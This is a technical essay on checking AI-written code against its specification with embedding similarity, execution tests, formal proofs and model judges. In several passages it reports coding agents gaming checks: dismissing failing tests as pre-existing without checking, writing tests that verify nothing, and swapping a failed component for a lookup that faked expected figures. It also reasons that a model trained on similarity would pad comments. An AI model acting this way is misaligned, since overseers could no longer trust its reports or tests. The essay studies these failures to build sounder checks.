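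$$\frac{\tfrac56(0.740)+\tfrac16}{\sqrt{\left(\tfrac56\right)^2+\left(\tfrac16\right)^2+2\cdot\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac16\cdot0.740}}\approx0.81$$

The program would still split by visit, but it would pass a threshold of 0.8 and score well above a faithful program without the docstring, which might get 0.745. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the model has the specification in its prompt and docstrings normally restate the task.

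The 0.81 figure is inferred from a simplified model, and no published test appears to add false comments to unfaithful code and measure its score against a specification. Related studies support the direction of the effect. In ordinary text search, *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) found that appending the query to passages that had never appeared in the top ten got them there more than 30% of the time. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that encoders favour passages that repeat the main name in the query. For code, *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing only the identifiers could raise a program's similarity to a chosen query in over 97% of pairs, and that the gains carried over to other encoders.

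### Selecting or training on the score

A team that uses the score to choose between programs will tend to pick the ones whose wording happens to score well. Suppose faithful programs score 0.005 higher on average than near-misses, and unrelated differences in wording add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 0.02. If five of ten candidates are faithful, the highest-scoring one is faithful about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick, and it scores about 0.03 above the average candidate. Most of that increase comes from wording, so the score makes the chosen program look much better than it is. These numbers are assumed, but the same thing happens whenever wording affects the score more than faithfulness does.

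Training a model on the score applies the same pressure repeatedly. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) came close to testing this in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, where they trained a small language model to solve arithmetic problems by writing programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. One version of the training rewarded correct answers and proper format. Another added a reward for similarity to a reference program, based on embedding cosine and shared names.

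They ran both versions with four prompts and tested each model in two ways, which gives eight comparisons. Adding the similarity reward raised measured similarity in seven and left it unchanged in the other. Accuracy fell in five and rose in three. With one prompt, similarity rose from 5.6% to 29.1% while accuracy fell from 85.3% to 73.6%. With another, similarity rose from 3.2% to 17.6% and accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.3%. Training also rewarded correct answers throughout, so training on similarity alone might do more harm.

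Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, used surface-level similarity to reference code as the only reward and also got mixed results. This reward raised one model's pass rate on HumanEval from 65.2% to 68.9% but lowered it from 13.4% to 7.1% on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of problems. Rewarding the same model for passing tests wasn't reliably better, and lowered its HumanEval pass rate to 59.1%.

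Similarity can work as a training reward if it is measured well enough. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training on similarity to a known-good patch improved a model's ability to repair code. But it used a 72-billion-parameter language model to score that similarity, which is very different from taking the cosine between two embeddings.

None of these three experiments rewarded a model for the cosine similarity between a specification and its code. A model rewarded this way would probably learn to restate the specification in comments and names, since that raises the score more easily than getting a data split right.

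### Stripping comments and renaming identifiers

The obvious remedy is to remove comments and docstrings from the code before encoding it, which a parser can do in a fraction of a second. The effect on performance depends on how much the encoder relied on them. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, performance barely changed on HumanEval but fell by 36 percentage points on MBPP. A team could also score the code with and without its comments. A large difference would show that the comments account for much of the score, but not whether they are true.

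Stripping comments leaves the names, which can also mislead. A function called `split_by_patient` can still split by visit. Replacing names with neutral ones removes that cue, but it lowers retrieval accuracy more than stripping comments does. *CLARC* measures this loss on 1,245 pairs of descriptions and C or C++ functions. Its descriptions avoid the functions' names, so they don't have HumanEval's built-in match. The table shows how often two commercial encoders ranked the right function first.

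| Kind of function | Voyage-code-3, original names | Voyage-code-3, neutral names | text-embedding-3-large, original names | text-embedding-3-large, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the standard library | 81.0% | 76.1% | 71.7% | 59.9% |
| Uses the project's own data types | 85.9% | 68.2% | 71.9% | 25.0% |
| Calls the project's own helper functions (included in the text) | 74.4% | 48.4% | 66.4% | 20.0% |

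Renaming loses little information when code consists mostly of standard operations, but a lot when a project's own names carry the meaning. Renaming therefore makes the check worse at what it does best, detecting code about the wrong subject. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes the same trade-off for language models that read code, where neutral names can't mislead the model but also remove useful information.

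In the hospital program, renaming would replace `train`, `test` and `scores` with placeholders but leave the library name `GroupShuffleSplit` and the column name `"patient_id"`. The word "patient" would remain in the faithful version only because the table's creator used it in the column name. If the column were called `pid`, the encoder would have much less to connect that line with the specification.

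More training helps in some cases. *CLARC* further trained an older encoder, CodeT5+, on code with neutral names. For functions that use only the standard library, the encoder then did almost as well on renamed versions as on the originals. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 when the right function always comes first, was 72.7 for the renamed functions and 74.5 for the originals. For functions with custom data types, it was 38.7 for the renamed functions and 60.6 for the originals. The same training made a newer encoder, OASIS, worse on functions with custom types, whether or not they were renamed.

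Gupta and colleagues had a language model describe each stripped program, then combined the description's similarity to the task with the code's similarity to the task. This raised the share of tasks where the right program ranked first from 18.9% to 31.7% on HumanEval and from 9.0% to 18.4% on MBPP, still far below the results with the original text. In a specification check, using a description also brings back the risk that it leaves out the defect.

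*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to programs that differ only in variable names, the form of a loop or the order of two branches. That should reduce false alarms from harmless rewrites. But swapping two branches is harmless only if the programmer also negates the condition. To learn this, an encoder would also need examples of programs that became wrong because the branches were swapped and the condition stayed the same.

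## Setting a pass mark and reading the result

To accept or reject code by its similarity score, a team needs to know how faithful and unfaithful programs score with the same encoder and the same kind of specification. Any pass mark has two error rates. The false accept rate is the share of unfaithful programs that score at or above the mark, and the false alarm rate is the share of faithful programs that score below it. Raising the mark reduces false accepts and increases false alarms. To interpret a result, the team also needs to know what share of its programs are unfaithful.

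### Why published figures don't supply a pass mark

Much of the published evidence consists of correlations between scores and correctness. Ghoummaid and colleagues, for example, report rank correlations of about 0.60 to 0.70 for MATCH. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If an encoder update lowered every score by 0.1, the correlation wouldn't change, but a team that kept its old pass mark would reject more code. A correlation also doesn't show how many faithful programs a team would have to flag to catch a given share of the unfaithful ones.

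A pass mark chosen for one encoder usually doesn't suit another. Tacheny showed this for English sentences, and Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, found the same for code. They looked for functions from one appliance controller that could be reused in another, and set a separate cosine cut-off for each of eight encoders, ranging from 0.528 to 0.915.

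Talukder and colleagues' method also shows the danger of setting a cut-off from the scores of compatible pairs alone. They used automatic rules to judge whether two functions were compatible, then chose the highest cut-off that kept every compatible pair. By definition, this is the score of the lowest-scoring compatible pair, however many incompatible pairs score higher. The rules approved only 128 of the 4,815 pairs above the cut-offs, or 2.7%. The team inspected 40 of the rejected pairs by hand and confirmed that 39 were incompatible, including 12 with a cosine of at least 0.90. This did little harm in their system, because the rules made the final decision. In a check without such rules, nearly all of the rejected pairs would be false accepts.

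Scores may also differ between programming languages. They do for the two correct programs on Jina AI's model card, although those programs also do different tasks. The effect of an omission on the score also depends on the specification's length. In the simplified model with unrelated requirements, a pass mark of 0.95 would reject code that omits one of five requirements but pass code that omits one of twenty.

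### Measuring the two distributions

The team starts by collecting approved specifications, each with several programs that somebody has confirmed are faithful to it. These programs need to have different names, layouts and comments. With only one tidy program per specification, the team would underestimate how much the scores of faithful programs vary and set the mark too high.

It then makes unfaithful versions by introducing known kinds of errors, such as a wrong comparison, a missing requirement, an unrequested step or a different method. Someone has to confirm that each error is real, because models asked for wrong code sometimes write correct code. This was rare with the small mechanical edits that Kapoor and Khan used, where only 3 of GPT-5.4's 4,112 first attempts passed their tests. Generating 926 tasks this way, each with a correct function, its tests and its wrong versions, cost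 about $109 at list prices.

Ordinary output tests won't confirm every departure from the specification. For the hospital program's split, the group would have to check whether any patient appears in both sets. The planted versions should also keep the comments the code-writing model normally produces, including any docstring that repeats the specification, because these can raise the score of unfaithful code.

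The team should choose the pass mark on one group of specifications and measure the error rates on another. If programs for the same specification appear in both groups, the measured rates will probably be too favourable, because that specification was also used to choose the mark. If the check catches 60 of 100 independent departures from specification, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 50% to 70%. The interval is wider if the 100 departures come from only ten specifications.

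Plotting the false accept and false reject rates against the pass mark shows the trade-off at each possible mark. The team should draw a separate false accept curve for each kind of departure, because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind. Suppose half of the unfaithful programs are for the wrong task and half are near-misses. The check flags all of the wrong-task programs, but only 20% of the near-misses and 20% of the faithful programs. It detects 60% of unfaithful programs overall, but it cannot distinguish near-misses from faithful programs.

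### Choosing the mark by cost

Let *p* be the share of all programs that are unfaithful, and let *u*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) be the densities of unfaithful and faithful programs at score *x*. The probability that a program with that score is unfaithful is

$$P(\text{unfaithful}\mid x)=\frac{p\,u(x)}{p\,u(x)+(1-p)\,f(x)}$$

If reviewing a program costs *r* and accepting an unfaithful one costs *C*, review is worthwhile when the probability that the program is unfaithful, given its score, is greater than *r*/*C*. For example, if accepting an unfaithful program costs as much as 20 reviews, the pass mark should be the score at which 5% of programs are unfaithful. This assumes that the probability falls as the score rises and that reviewers catch every unfaithful program.

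The calibration set can't be used to estimate *p*, because the team decided how many departures to plant in it. The team has to estimate *p* by reviewing a random sample of real programs, including some that passed. If people review only flagged programs, they won't find out how many unfaithful programs the check accepts.

Tacheny's calibration method fits an increasing curve that converts an encoder's cosines to the scale of human sentence-similarity ratings. Depending on the encoder, 29% to 73% of the sentence pairs that scored at least 0.8 before calibration had a human rating that high, compared with 79% to 86% after calibration. A team could fit the same kind of curve to faithful and unfaithful programs to estimate the probability that code is faithful to its specification.

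Such a curve makes scores easier to read, but it never reverses their order, so it can't separate programs that the encoder fails to separate. It also depends on the judgements used to fit it. On two datasets in which people had rated sentences under different guidelines, Tacheny's calibrated scores were off by 0.06 to 0.14 on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 on new pairs from the original benchmark. For three of the six encoders, the calibrated scores were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were on both datasets.

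The team has to repeat the calibration whenever it changes the encoder, the encoder's instructions or the way long files are split. A provider can also update a hosted encoder, which the team can detect by storing the embeddings of a few fixed texts and regularly recomputing them for comparison. Kapoor and Khan used a similar test when they reran their local encoders, requiring a cosine of at least 0.999 between old and new vectors. The team also has to recalibrate when it adopts a new code-writing model, since the model may make different mistakes or write longer comments.

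### What a pass is worth

Suppose a team checks 1,000 programs, of which 100 are unfaithful. The check flags 60% of the unfaithful programs and 20% of the faithful ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Faithful | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Only a quarter of the 240 flagged programs are unfaithful, so a flag is a reason to look at the code but doesn't show that it is wrong. Of the 760 accepted programs, 40 are unfaithful, so a pass reduces the chance that a program is unfaithful from 10% to 5.3%.

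These percentages depend on how often the code-writing model departs from the specification. If 300 of the 1,000 programs were unfaithful and the check had the same error rates, it would accept 680 programs, of which 120 (17.6%) would be unfaithful. A program that passed would then be more likely to be unfaithful than an unchecked program in the original example.

Whether the check is worth using depends on how much harm a missed departure does. The check in the table requires 240 reviews and misses 40 departures. Accepting everything requires no reviews and misses 100 departures, while reviewing everything requires 1,000 reviews and misses none. The check is therefore the best option only when a miss is as bad as losing the time needed for between 4 and 19 reviews. At the 48 minutes per review in the InfoQ study, 19 reviews take about 15 hours. A published result that overstates how well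 a diagnostic classifier works would probably harm the hospital group more than losing 15 hours of work, so the group should review every program.

### What near-misses do to the error rates

The check in that example is better at separating programs than ordinary encoders are with near-misses. In Kapoor and Khan's benchmark, a wrong version scored at least as high as the correct function in 44.3% of comparisons. An idealised calculation converts this figure into error rates at a pass mark. Assume that the scores of correct programs and near-misses follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that their means are *d* standard deviations apart. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so

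$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)=0.443\quad\Rightarrow\quad d\approx0.2$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. To flag 90% of near-misses, the mark must be 1.28 standard deviations above their mean. That is only 1.08 above the mean of the correct programs, and Φ(1.08) ≈ 0.86, so the check also flags about 86% of the correct programs.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of separation.

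| Chance that the faithful program scores higher | Separation *d* | Faithful programs flagged when the check flags 90% of unfaithful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 55.7% (average encoder, near-misses) | 0.20 | 86% |
| 67.8% (Gemini Embedding 2, near-misses) | 0.65 | 74% |
| 78% (the check in the previous example) | 1.10 | 57% |
| 90% (MATCH, upper estimate) | 1.81 | 30% |
| 96.5% | 2.56 | 10% |

Real scores may not follow normal distributions. The benchmark also compared each wrong version with the correct function for the same task, but scores vary from one specification to another. This variation widens both distributions without moving their means apart, so a single mark for all specifications would probably do worse than the 86% suggests.

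With a separation of 0.2, the score barely changes the probability that a program is unfaithful. Each additional standard deviation in a program's score divides the odds that it is unfaithful by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. If 10% of programs are near-misses and the rest are faithful, a program must score 3.7 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two means for its chance of being unfaithful to fall to 5%. Fewer than one in 5,000 faithful programs would score that high, so a team that accepts at most a 5% risk would have to review almost every program.

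Harmless differences between programs make it even harder to set a pass mark. Kapoor and Khan's study and Sun and colleagues' study of rewrites both used the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In the first, the highest-scoring wrong version scored above the correct function by a median of about 0.002. In the second, harmless rewrites moved the embeddings by average cosine distances ranging from 0.010 for light changes to control flow to 0.087 for heavy insertion of dead code.

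These figures are not directly comparable. The 0.002 is a difference between two scores against a description, while the others are distances between two programs, which only limit how far the score can change. For vectors of length 1,

$$|\cos(s,c')-\cos(s,c)|=|s\cdot(c'-c)|\le\|c'-c\|=\sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(c,c'))}$$

At a distance of 0.010, the score can therefore change by anywhere from 0 to about 0.14. If the embedding moved in a direction unrelated to the specification, a score of 0.7 would fall by about 0.007, more than three times the median gap. A team can measure the actual change during calibration by scoring several harmless rewrites of each faithful program against its specification.

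### Comparing several answers with each other

Embedding similarity can also be used without a specification. A team generates the same program several times with a model and measures how similar the answers are, on the theory that a model that can solve a problem will solve it consistently. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five language models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. Each model generated one main answer and ten others per problem. The score was the average cosine similarity between the main answer's embedding and the others, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, using Jina AI's older code encoder.

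They compared this score with other ways of predicting whether the main answer was correct. Functional entropy uses a language model to group answers that would behave identically, then measures how spread out the answers are across those groups. CodeBLEU compares the wording, syntax and data flow of programs. Minimum token negentropy needs only one answer and measures the model's certainty at its least certain token. In P(True), the model judges whether its own answer is right. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one.

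| Predictor | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding cosine | 0.724–0.804 | 0.610–0.645 | 0.665–0.726 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.744–0.813 | 0.658–0.690 | not available |
| Functional entropy | 0.829–0.859 | 0.628–0.701 | 0.674–0.840 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.766–0.797 | 0.632–0.674 | 0.623–0.712 |
| P(True) | 0.752–0.830 | 0.529–0.687 | 0.647–0.818 |

The cosine predicted correctness better than chance in all 15 settings, but it was rarely the best choice. CodeBLEU did better in all ten Python and Java settings, and functional entropy did better in 14 of the 15 settings overall. Minimum token negentropy, which doesn't need the extra answers, did better in 10 of the 15.

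The cosine was also a poor estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. For GPT-4o-mini on SQL, only 21% of the answers were correct, and the average gap between the score and the share of correct answers was 0.756. Adding the two figures suggests an average score of about 0.97. The same calculation gives an average score between 0.91 and 0.97 in all 15 settings, although the share of correct answers ranged from 21% to 91%. A fixed pass mark of 0.9 would probably have accepted most answers in every setting.

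We can learn little about the specification check from these results, because Bouchard and colleagues compared answers only with each other. A model that misreads a requirement can misread it the same way every time. If all eleven hospital programs split the data by visit, they would agree closely but all be unfaithful to the specification.

### Whether the score measures faithfulness

Calibration shows how often code with a given score is faithful in a particular collection. Psychologists ask the broader question of whether a test measures what people take it to measure, which they call *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to tests of attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and applies it to language model benchmarks. The attribute being tested is called the construct, which here is faithfulness to the specification.

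*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes two main threats to construct validity, both identified by the psychologist Messick. A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as a similarity score largely does when it barely changes in response to a wrong comparison or a different way of splitting data. Scores can also depend on things the test is not meant to measure, such as variable names and comments. Messick used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for cases where this makes a test easier to pass without the relevant skill. For example, a docstring copied from the specification would make it easier for unfaithful code to pass.

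A measure of correctness should correlate more closely with correctness than with other properties of the code, so one way to examine a score's validity is to check what else it correlates with. Naik found that CodeBERTScore correlates much more closely with editing effort than with passing the tests. CodeBERTScore compares code with reference code, so the result doesn't transfer directly to comparing code with a specification. But it shows that a metric meant to measure whether code works can mostly measure how much the code resembles another program.

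*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a score's validity must be shown for the particular claim and use, and that good predictions alone don't establish it. For example, evidence that cosine similarity can detect a date parser submitted in place of a classifier wouldn't show that it can determine whether the classifier splits its data by patient.

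A calibrated pass mark also depends on the planted departures resembling real ones. If the team plants only wrong operators, but its code-writing model mostly substitutes one statistical method for another, the measured error rates won't apply to the programs it checks. Adding a second encoder doesn't solve this, because two encoders trained on similar pairs of code and comments can agree just because both respond to the same words.

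## Comparison with running the code

A similarity score comes from a program's text, which is only indirect evidence of what the program does. An *execution test* runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It can catch nearly correct code that a similarity check accepts, but only if one of the inputs exposes the error.

### What a test needs and what it establishes

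A test needs an input, an expected result and an environment in which the program can run. In the power-of-two example from ExecRetrieval, the one-character edit might change the similarity score by only a few thousandths, but a test with an input of 2 fails because the function returns 1 instead of 2. The team also doesn't have to choose a pass mark, because the test only checks whether the result matches the expected one.

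A test exposes a fault only if its input triggers it. If the hospital program used `> 18` instead of `>= 18`, a test with participants aged 10 and 40 would pass, and only a participant aged exactly 18 would expose the error. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected results for the tested inputs in that environment.

Sometimes a test fails because the test is wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, built a benchmark from the histories of open-source projects and dropped five of 100 candidate tasks because their tests required behaviour that the specifications didn't mention. At a checkpoint, tests like these would cause false alarms.

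The hospital group's main difficulty is that it has no expected macro-F1 to test against.

### Testing without a known answer

The group can instead test a property, a statement that must be true of any faithful program's behaviour. Here the property is that no patient appears in both sets. The script would first need its two splitting lines moved into a function, here called `split_data`. The test then needs only a small made-up table of ten patients with five visits each:

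```python
visits = pd.DataFrame({"patient_id": np.repeat(np.arange(10), 5)})
train, test = split_data(visits, seed=0)
assert set(train["patient_id"]).isdisjoint(test["patient_id"])
```

The faithful program always passes. The faulty one picks 10 of the 50 rows at random for the test set, and it passes only if those rows are all the visits of two patients. There are 45 ways to choose two patients and about 10.3 billion ways to choose ten rows, so the chance is about one in 228 million. But if every patient had only one visit, the faulty program would always pass.

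A function that put every patient in the training set would pass too. The group therefore needs a second test, which expects two of the ten patients in the test set. Writing this test reveals an ambiguity in the specification, because "20% for testing" could mean 20% of patients or 20% of visits. `GroupShuffleSplit` takes 20% of patients, who can account for much more or less than 20% of visits when some patients have many more visits than others. Someone should ask the person who approved the specification which meaning they intended.

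Property-testing tools such as the Python library Hypothesis generate many random inputs and check that a property holds for each. Some useful properties relate two runs of the same program. For example, adding participants under 18 to the data should leave the macro-F1 unchanged, as long as the seeds are fixed and training is repeatable. A program without the age limit would probably fail this test, which doesn't require knowing the correct macro-F1.

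The properties have to be strict enough that faulty code fails them. The essay *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* argues that language models tend to write obvious properties and miss the subtle ones, which are the most valuable. For the hospital program, an obvious property would be that neither set is empty, but the faulty split satisfies it.

If a team has a trusted implementation, it can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This avoids the false alarms that differences in names and layout cause when a team compares embeddings. Random choices can still cause false alarms, because two hospital programs that both follow the specification could split the patients differently and report different scores. The team could compare only the parts that involve no chance, such as the calculation of macro-F1. For example, if eight test rows have diagnosis A, two have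 diagnosis B, and the classifier predicts A for all ten, macro-F1 is about 0.44 and micro-F1 is 0.80, so the team could detect a program that reports micro-F1 instead of macro-F1.

### Behaviour that no test exercises

Test suites often leave out inputs on which a program fails. In 2023, Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which added many more tests to the HumanEval problems to create HumanEval+. The gap in pass rates between the two sets is still large for newer models. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) generated 1,640 programs for these problems with Claude Opus 4.7. Of these, 1,519 passed the original tests and 1,270 passed the larger set. So at least 249 programs, about one in six of those that passed the original tests, failed on something those tests didn't cover.

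Larger programs leave more room for faults that tests miss. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude agents rebuild ten Linux utilities from their documentation. The agents turned each manual into a checklist of features, wrote tests for every item, and then wrote code until the tests passed. Their version of `less`, a program for viewing text files, accepted and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. Four rounds of auditing did not catch these faults, and neither did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option.

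The rebuilt version of `make`, which compiles software from source files, passed all the agents' tests but could initially build little more than a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and adding them took about another week. Building real software was a much stronger test than hundreds of small checks derived from the same manual as the code.

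A team can find out what a test catches by putting a known fault into the code and rerunning the test. freeCodeCamp's *how to stop letting ai agents fake their own tests* demonstrates this with two tests that both pass on working code. Once the original bug is back in the code, one test fails and the other still passes, which shows that the second checks nothing useful. The hospital group could do the same by replacing `GroupShuffleSplit` with `ShuffleSplit`. The near-misses it planted to calibrate a similarity check would work equally well as known faults.

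### Tests that share the code's mistake

A model that misreads a specification may repeat the mistake in its tests. If it took "by patient" to mean that each row is a patient, it could test that 80% of the rows are in the training set, and the faulty program would pass.

Wang and colleagues measured how reliable coding agents' own tests are. They gave ten agents 73 software features to build in successive stages, 263 in total. Each stage came with a requirements document and the exact names and function signatures to use. The agents could write and run their own tests but never saw the tests that decided whether a stage had succeeded.

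The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. The code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing its own tests was almost no evidence that an agent's code was right. Errors carried over from earlier stages don't explain this. When the previous stage had succeeded, the code passed the hidden tests in 70.2% of stages, and in 71.3% of those where the agent's own tests had passed. When the previous stage had failed, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%.

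Testing more of the specification helped somewhat. Code passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of the stages where the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion, and in 42.1% of those where they exercised only some. But a test can cover the right requirement and still check for the wrong result. The code failed the hidden tests in 239 stages even though the agent's checks covered every criterion, its own tests passed, and the stage just before had not failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures. The hidden tests were mostly fair. In a sample of 60, the first failed expectation was stated in the specification in 34 cases, implied by it in 12, and implied by the existing code in the other 14.

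Agents also tended to dismiss test failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing, but it had run the test on the starting code to check in only 23 of those 321. A team that uses tests as a checkpoint shouldn't let the agent that wrote the code dismiss a failure.

If someone other than the coder writes the tests from the approved specification, the code and tests are less likely to share a misreading. Writing the tests before the code isn't enough, since the agents that rebuilt the Linux utilities did that and still produced weak tests.

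### Right results from the wrong method

An ordinary test compares outputs, so it can't distinguish two methods that give the same output. In Shafique and colleagues' study, the agents' version of `ptx`, which indexes the words in a text, ran in quadratic time, while the original runs in linear time. If a specification required the faster algorithm, comparing the two indexes wouldn't reveal the substitution, but timing the program on inputs of increasing length would.

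When a program uses a different method from the one specified, the tester can often find an input on which the two methods give different results. Suppose a specification requires filling in missing values with the median. For the values 1, 2, 9 and one missing, the median is 2 and the mean is 4, so this input exposes a program that uses the mean. The tester has to suspect beforehand that the program might use the mean, or at least choose data on which most alternatives to the median would give a different answer.

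Machine-learning experiments are harder to test in this way because a run can take hours and many methods produce plausible results. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using ABE-Ralph, a system that reproduces published experiments and audits the results. It starts from a contract that lists the original paper's claims, datasets, baselines, measures and required components, and sets limits on time and computing. An agent finds the data and any existing code, plans the program, tries it on 5 to 10 samples and then runs the full experiment.

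Three checks follow. The first examines the reported figures, the second uses a language model to review the report against the paper's claims, and the third parses the program to see whether it contains the required components. The formula for the second check uses embeddings, but the algorithm in the appendix prompts a language model instead, so the study provides no evidence about embedding similarity.

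ABE-Ralph attempted 30 reproductions in 12 areas of machine learning. It reports that 93% ran successfully, but 17 of the 30 had at least one of the faults in the table, with 33 faults in total.

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent ran one of three required configurations of an image generator |
| Unreported change to the protocol | 6 | The agent trained a summarisation model from scratch on 50,000 samples instead of starting from the pretrained version |
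| Core method or comparison missing or replaced | 5 | The agent tested a language model on different tasks from those in the paper |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | An image classifier did worse than older designs when trained on a small dataset |
| Wrong names in the results file | 2 | The program wrote "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

One of the five runs with a missing or replaced method involved a system that retrieves documents and generates answers from them. According to the main text, the generator failed to compile and the agent replaced it with an exact-string lookup, which reproduced the expected figures without any training. According to the appendix, however, retrieval failed and the generator answered from memory, getting 1.8% of answers exactly right instead of 42.1%. Both would be drift, but checking the figures would catch only the second.

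The counts are a rough guide because the categories are broad. One run counts as a method failure because its training was unstable, though instability isn't a departure from the method. The contracts also allowed some reductions. Yu and colleagues' printed example permits smaller batches and fewer passes through the data, so a smaller run is drift only if it exceeds what its contract allows.

Yu and colleagues also removed each check in turn. The overall quality score fell by 5.5 points without the model review, 1.6 without the code check and 0.7 without the check of the figures. This fits the view that plausible figures are weak evidence of a faithful method. However, the score covers the whole reproduction, including its design and completeness, so these drops don't show what share of the faults each check found.

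Tests can catch many of these shortcuts if they record what happens during the run. The hospital group could wrap `build_classifier` to record its seed and the training rows it receives. The record would show whether the program used five different seeds and trained on the expected number of patients. This check has to run during the real experiment, because a program can process a small test table correctly and still drop most of the real data.

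The group could shuffle the diagnoses in the training set to detect whether a program reads the answers from the test set. Such a program would score as well as before, while a real classifier's macro-F1 should fall to about chance.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every permitted input, including those that no test exercises. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this, the programmer states what each function requires and guarantees, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets those statements. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that the verifier can reject correct code if the programmer hasn't supplied enough intermediate steps.

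The proof shows that the code satisfies the formal specification, but someone still has to establish that the formal specification matches the approved text. No algorithm can guarantee this match, according to *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), because the approved text is in ordinary language. For example, a function that returns two empty sets satisfies a specification that requires only that no patient appear in both sets. Experts also make such mistakes. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites an earlier tool that found ten specification errors in six verified systems, and each error let an incorrect program pass.

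Vempaty and colleagues show that a successful proof may establish little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its HumanEval programs. Of those, 94.7% guaranteed nothing about their output, and only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a definition in a separate specification. These results may be due to the prompt, whose example had no such guarantee, and a guarantee can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. Most of the code was right, since 92.6% of all the programs passed HumanEval's original tests, but the proofs weren't evidence of that.

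Their own system requires every proof to refer to the formal specification. Even so, 11.5% of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8% of 1,545 failed on another. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, and the rest from specifications that leave something out. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap when models wrote both the formal specification and the code. On average, 71.0% of programs met the model's own specification, but only 44.1% met one that also covered everything the problem required.

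A team can test a formal specification by running it as a check on outputs known to be right or wrong, or by comparing it with the approved text. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison by back-translation. One model describes the formal specification in English without access to the original requirement, and a second model checks whether the description and the requirement mean the same thing.

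The tests of claimcheck covered 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement in four languages. All 182 mismatched Dafny examples pass the verifier. Claimcheck flagged 94.5% of them and accepted 91.7% of the matching ones, an average of 93.1%. A single model call given both texts averaged 84.0%, or 88.9% with the same guidance as claimcheck about harmless rewrites and common errors. In the other three languages, claimcheck averaged 88% to 91%.

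When Amster and colleagues showed the requirement to the describing model, the share of mismatches caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, which supports the concern that the description may follow the requirement rather than the formal statement. The benefit of back-translation depends on the judge. With the strongest judge they tried, a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the formal statement was within a point of the single call with guidance. The examples are short, and a specification for a whole program would be harder to compare.

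Back-translation can miss a logically vacuous specification. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a formal version of a mathematical statement passed this kind of review even though its assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them. The system now tests for this by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and checking whether the proof still works.

### Which departures each check catches

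The table compares both checks on versions of the hospital program. No published study appears to have measured how reduced data affects a similarity score, so the entry for reduced data is inferred from the effects of other small edits.

| Departure | Similarity score | Execution tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong topic (a date parser) | Usually catches it | Almost any test catches it |
| Wrong operator (`> 18`) | Little better than chance | Catch it if a test participant is exactly 18 |
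| Missing requirement (no age limit) | May catch it in a short specification, but probably not in a long one | Catch it if the test data include someone under 18 and the test checks for their removal |
| Substituted method (split by visit) | Unreliable, and depends on how much the wording changes | Catch it if a test looks for patients in both sets, but not if it checks only that the program prints a score |
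| Reduced data (only the first 1,000 rows) | Probably misses it | Catch it if a check counts the rows during the real run |
| Unrequested addition (dropping outliers) | Usually misses a short one | Catch it if the test data include an outlier and the test expects it to remain |

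## Comparison with people and model judges reading the code

An execution test catches the hospital program's faulty split only if somebody thinks to check for patients in both sets. Anyone who reads the code alongside the specification has a reason to check, because the specification requires a split "by patient". The reader can be a person or a *model judge*, a language model that receives both texts and judges whether they agree. Either can compare one requirement with one line of code, which an encoder that turns each text into a single vector cannot do.

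### Reading one statement at a time

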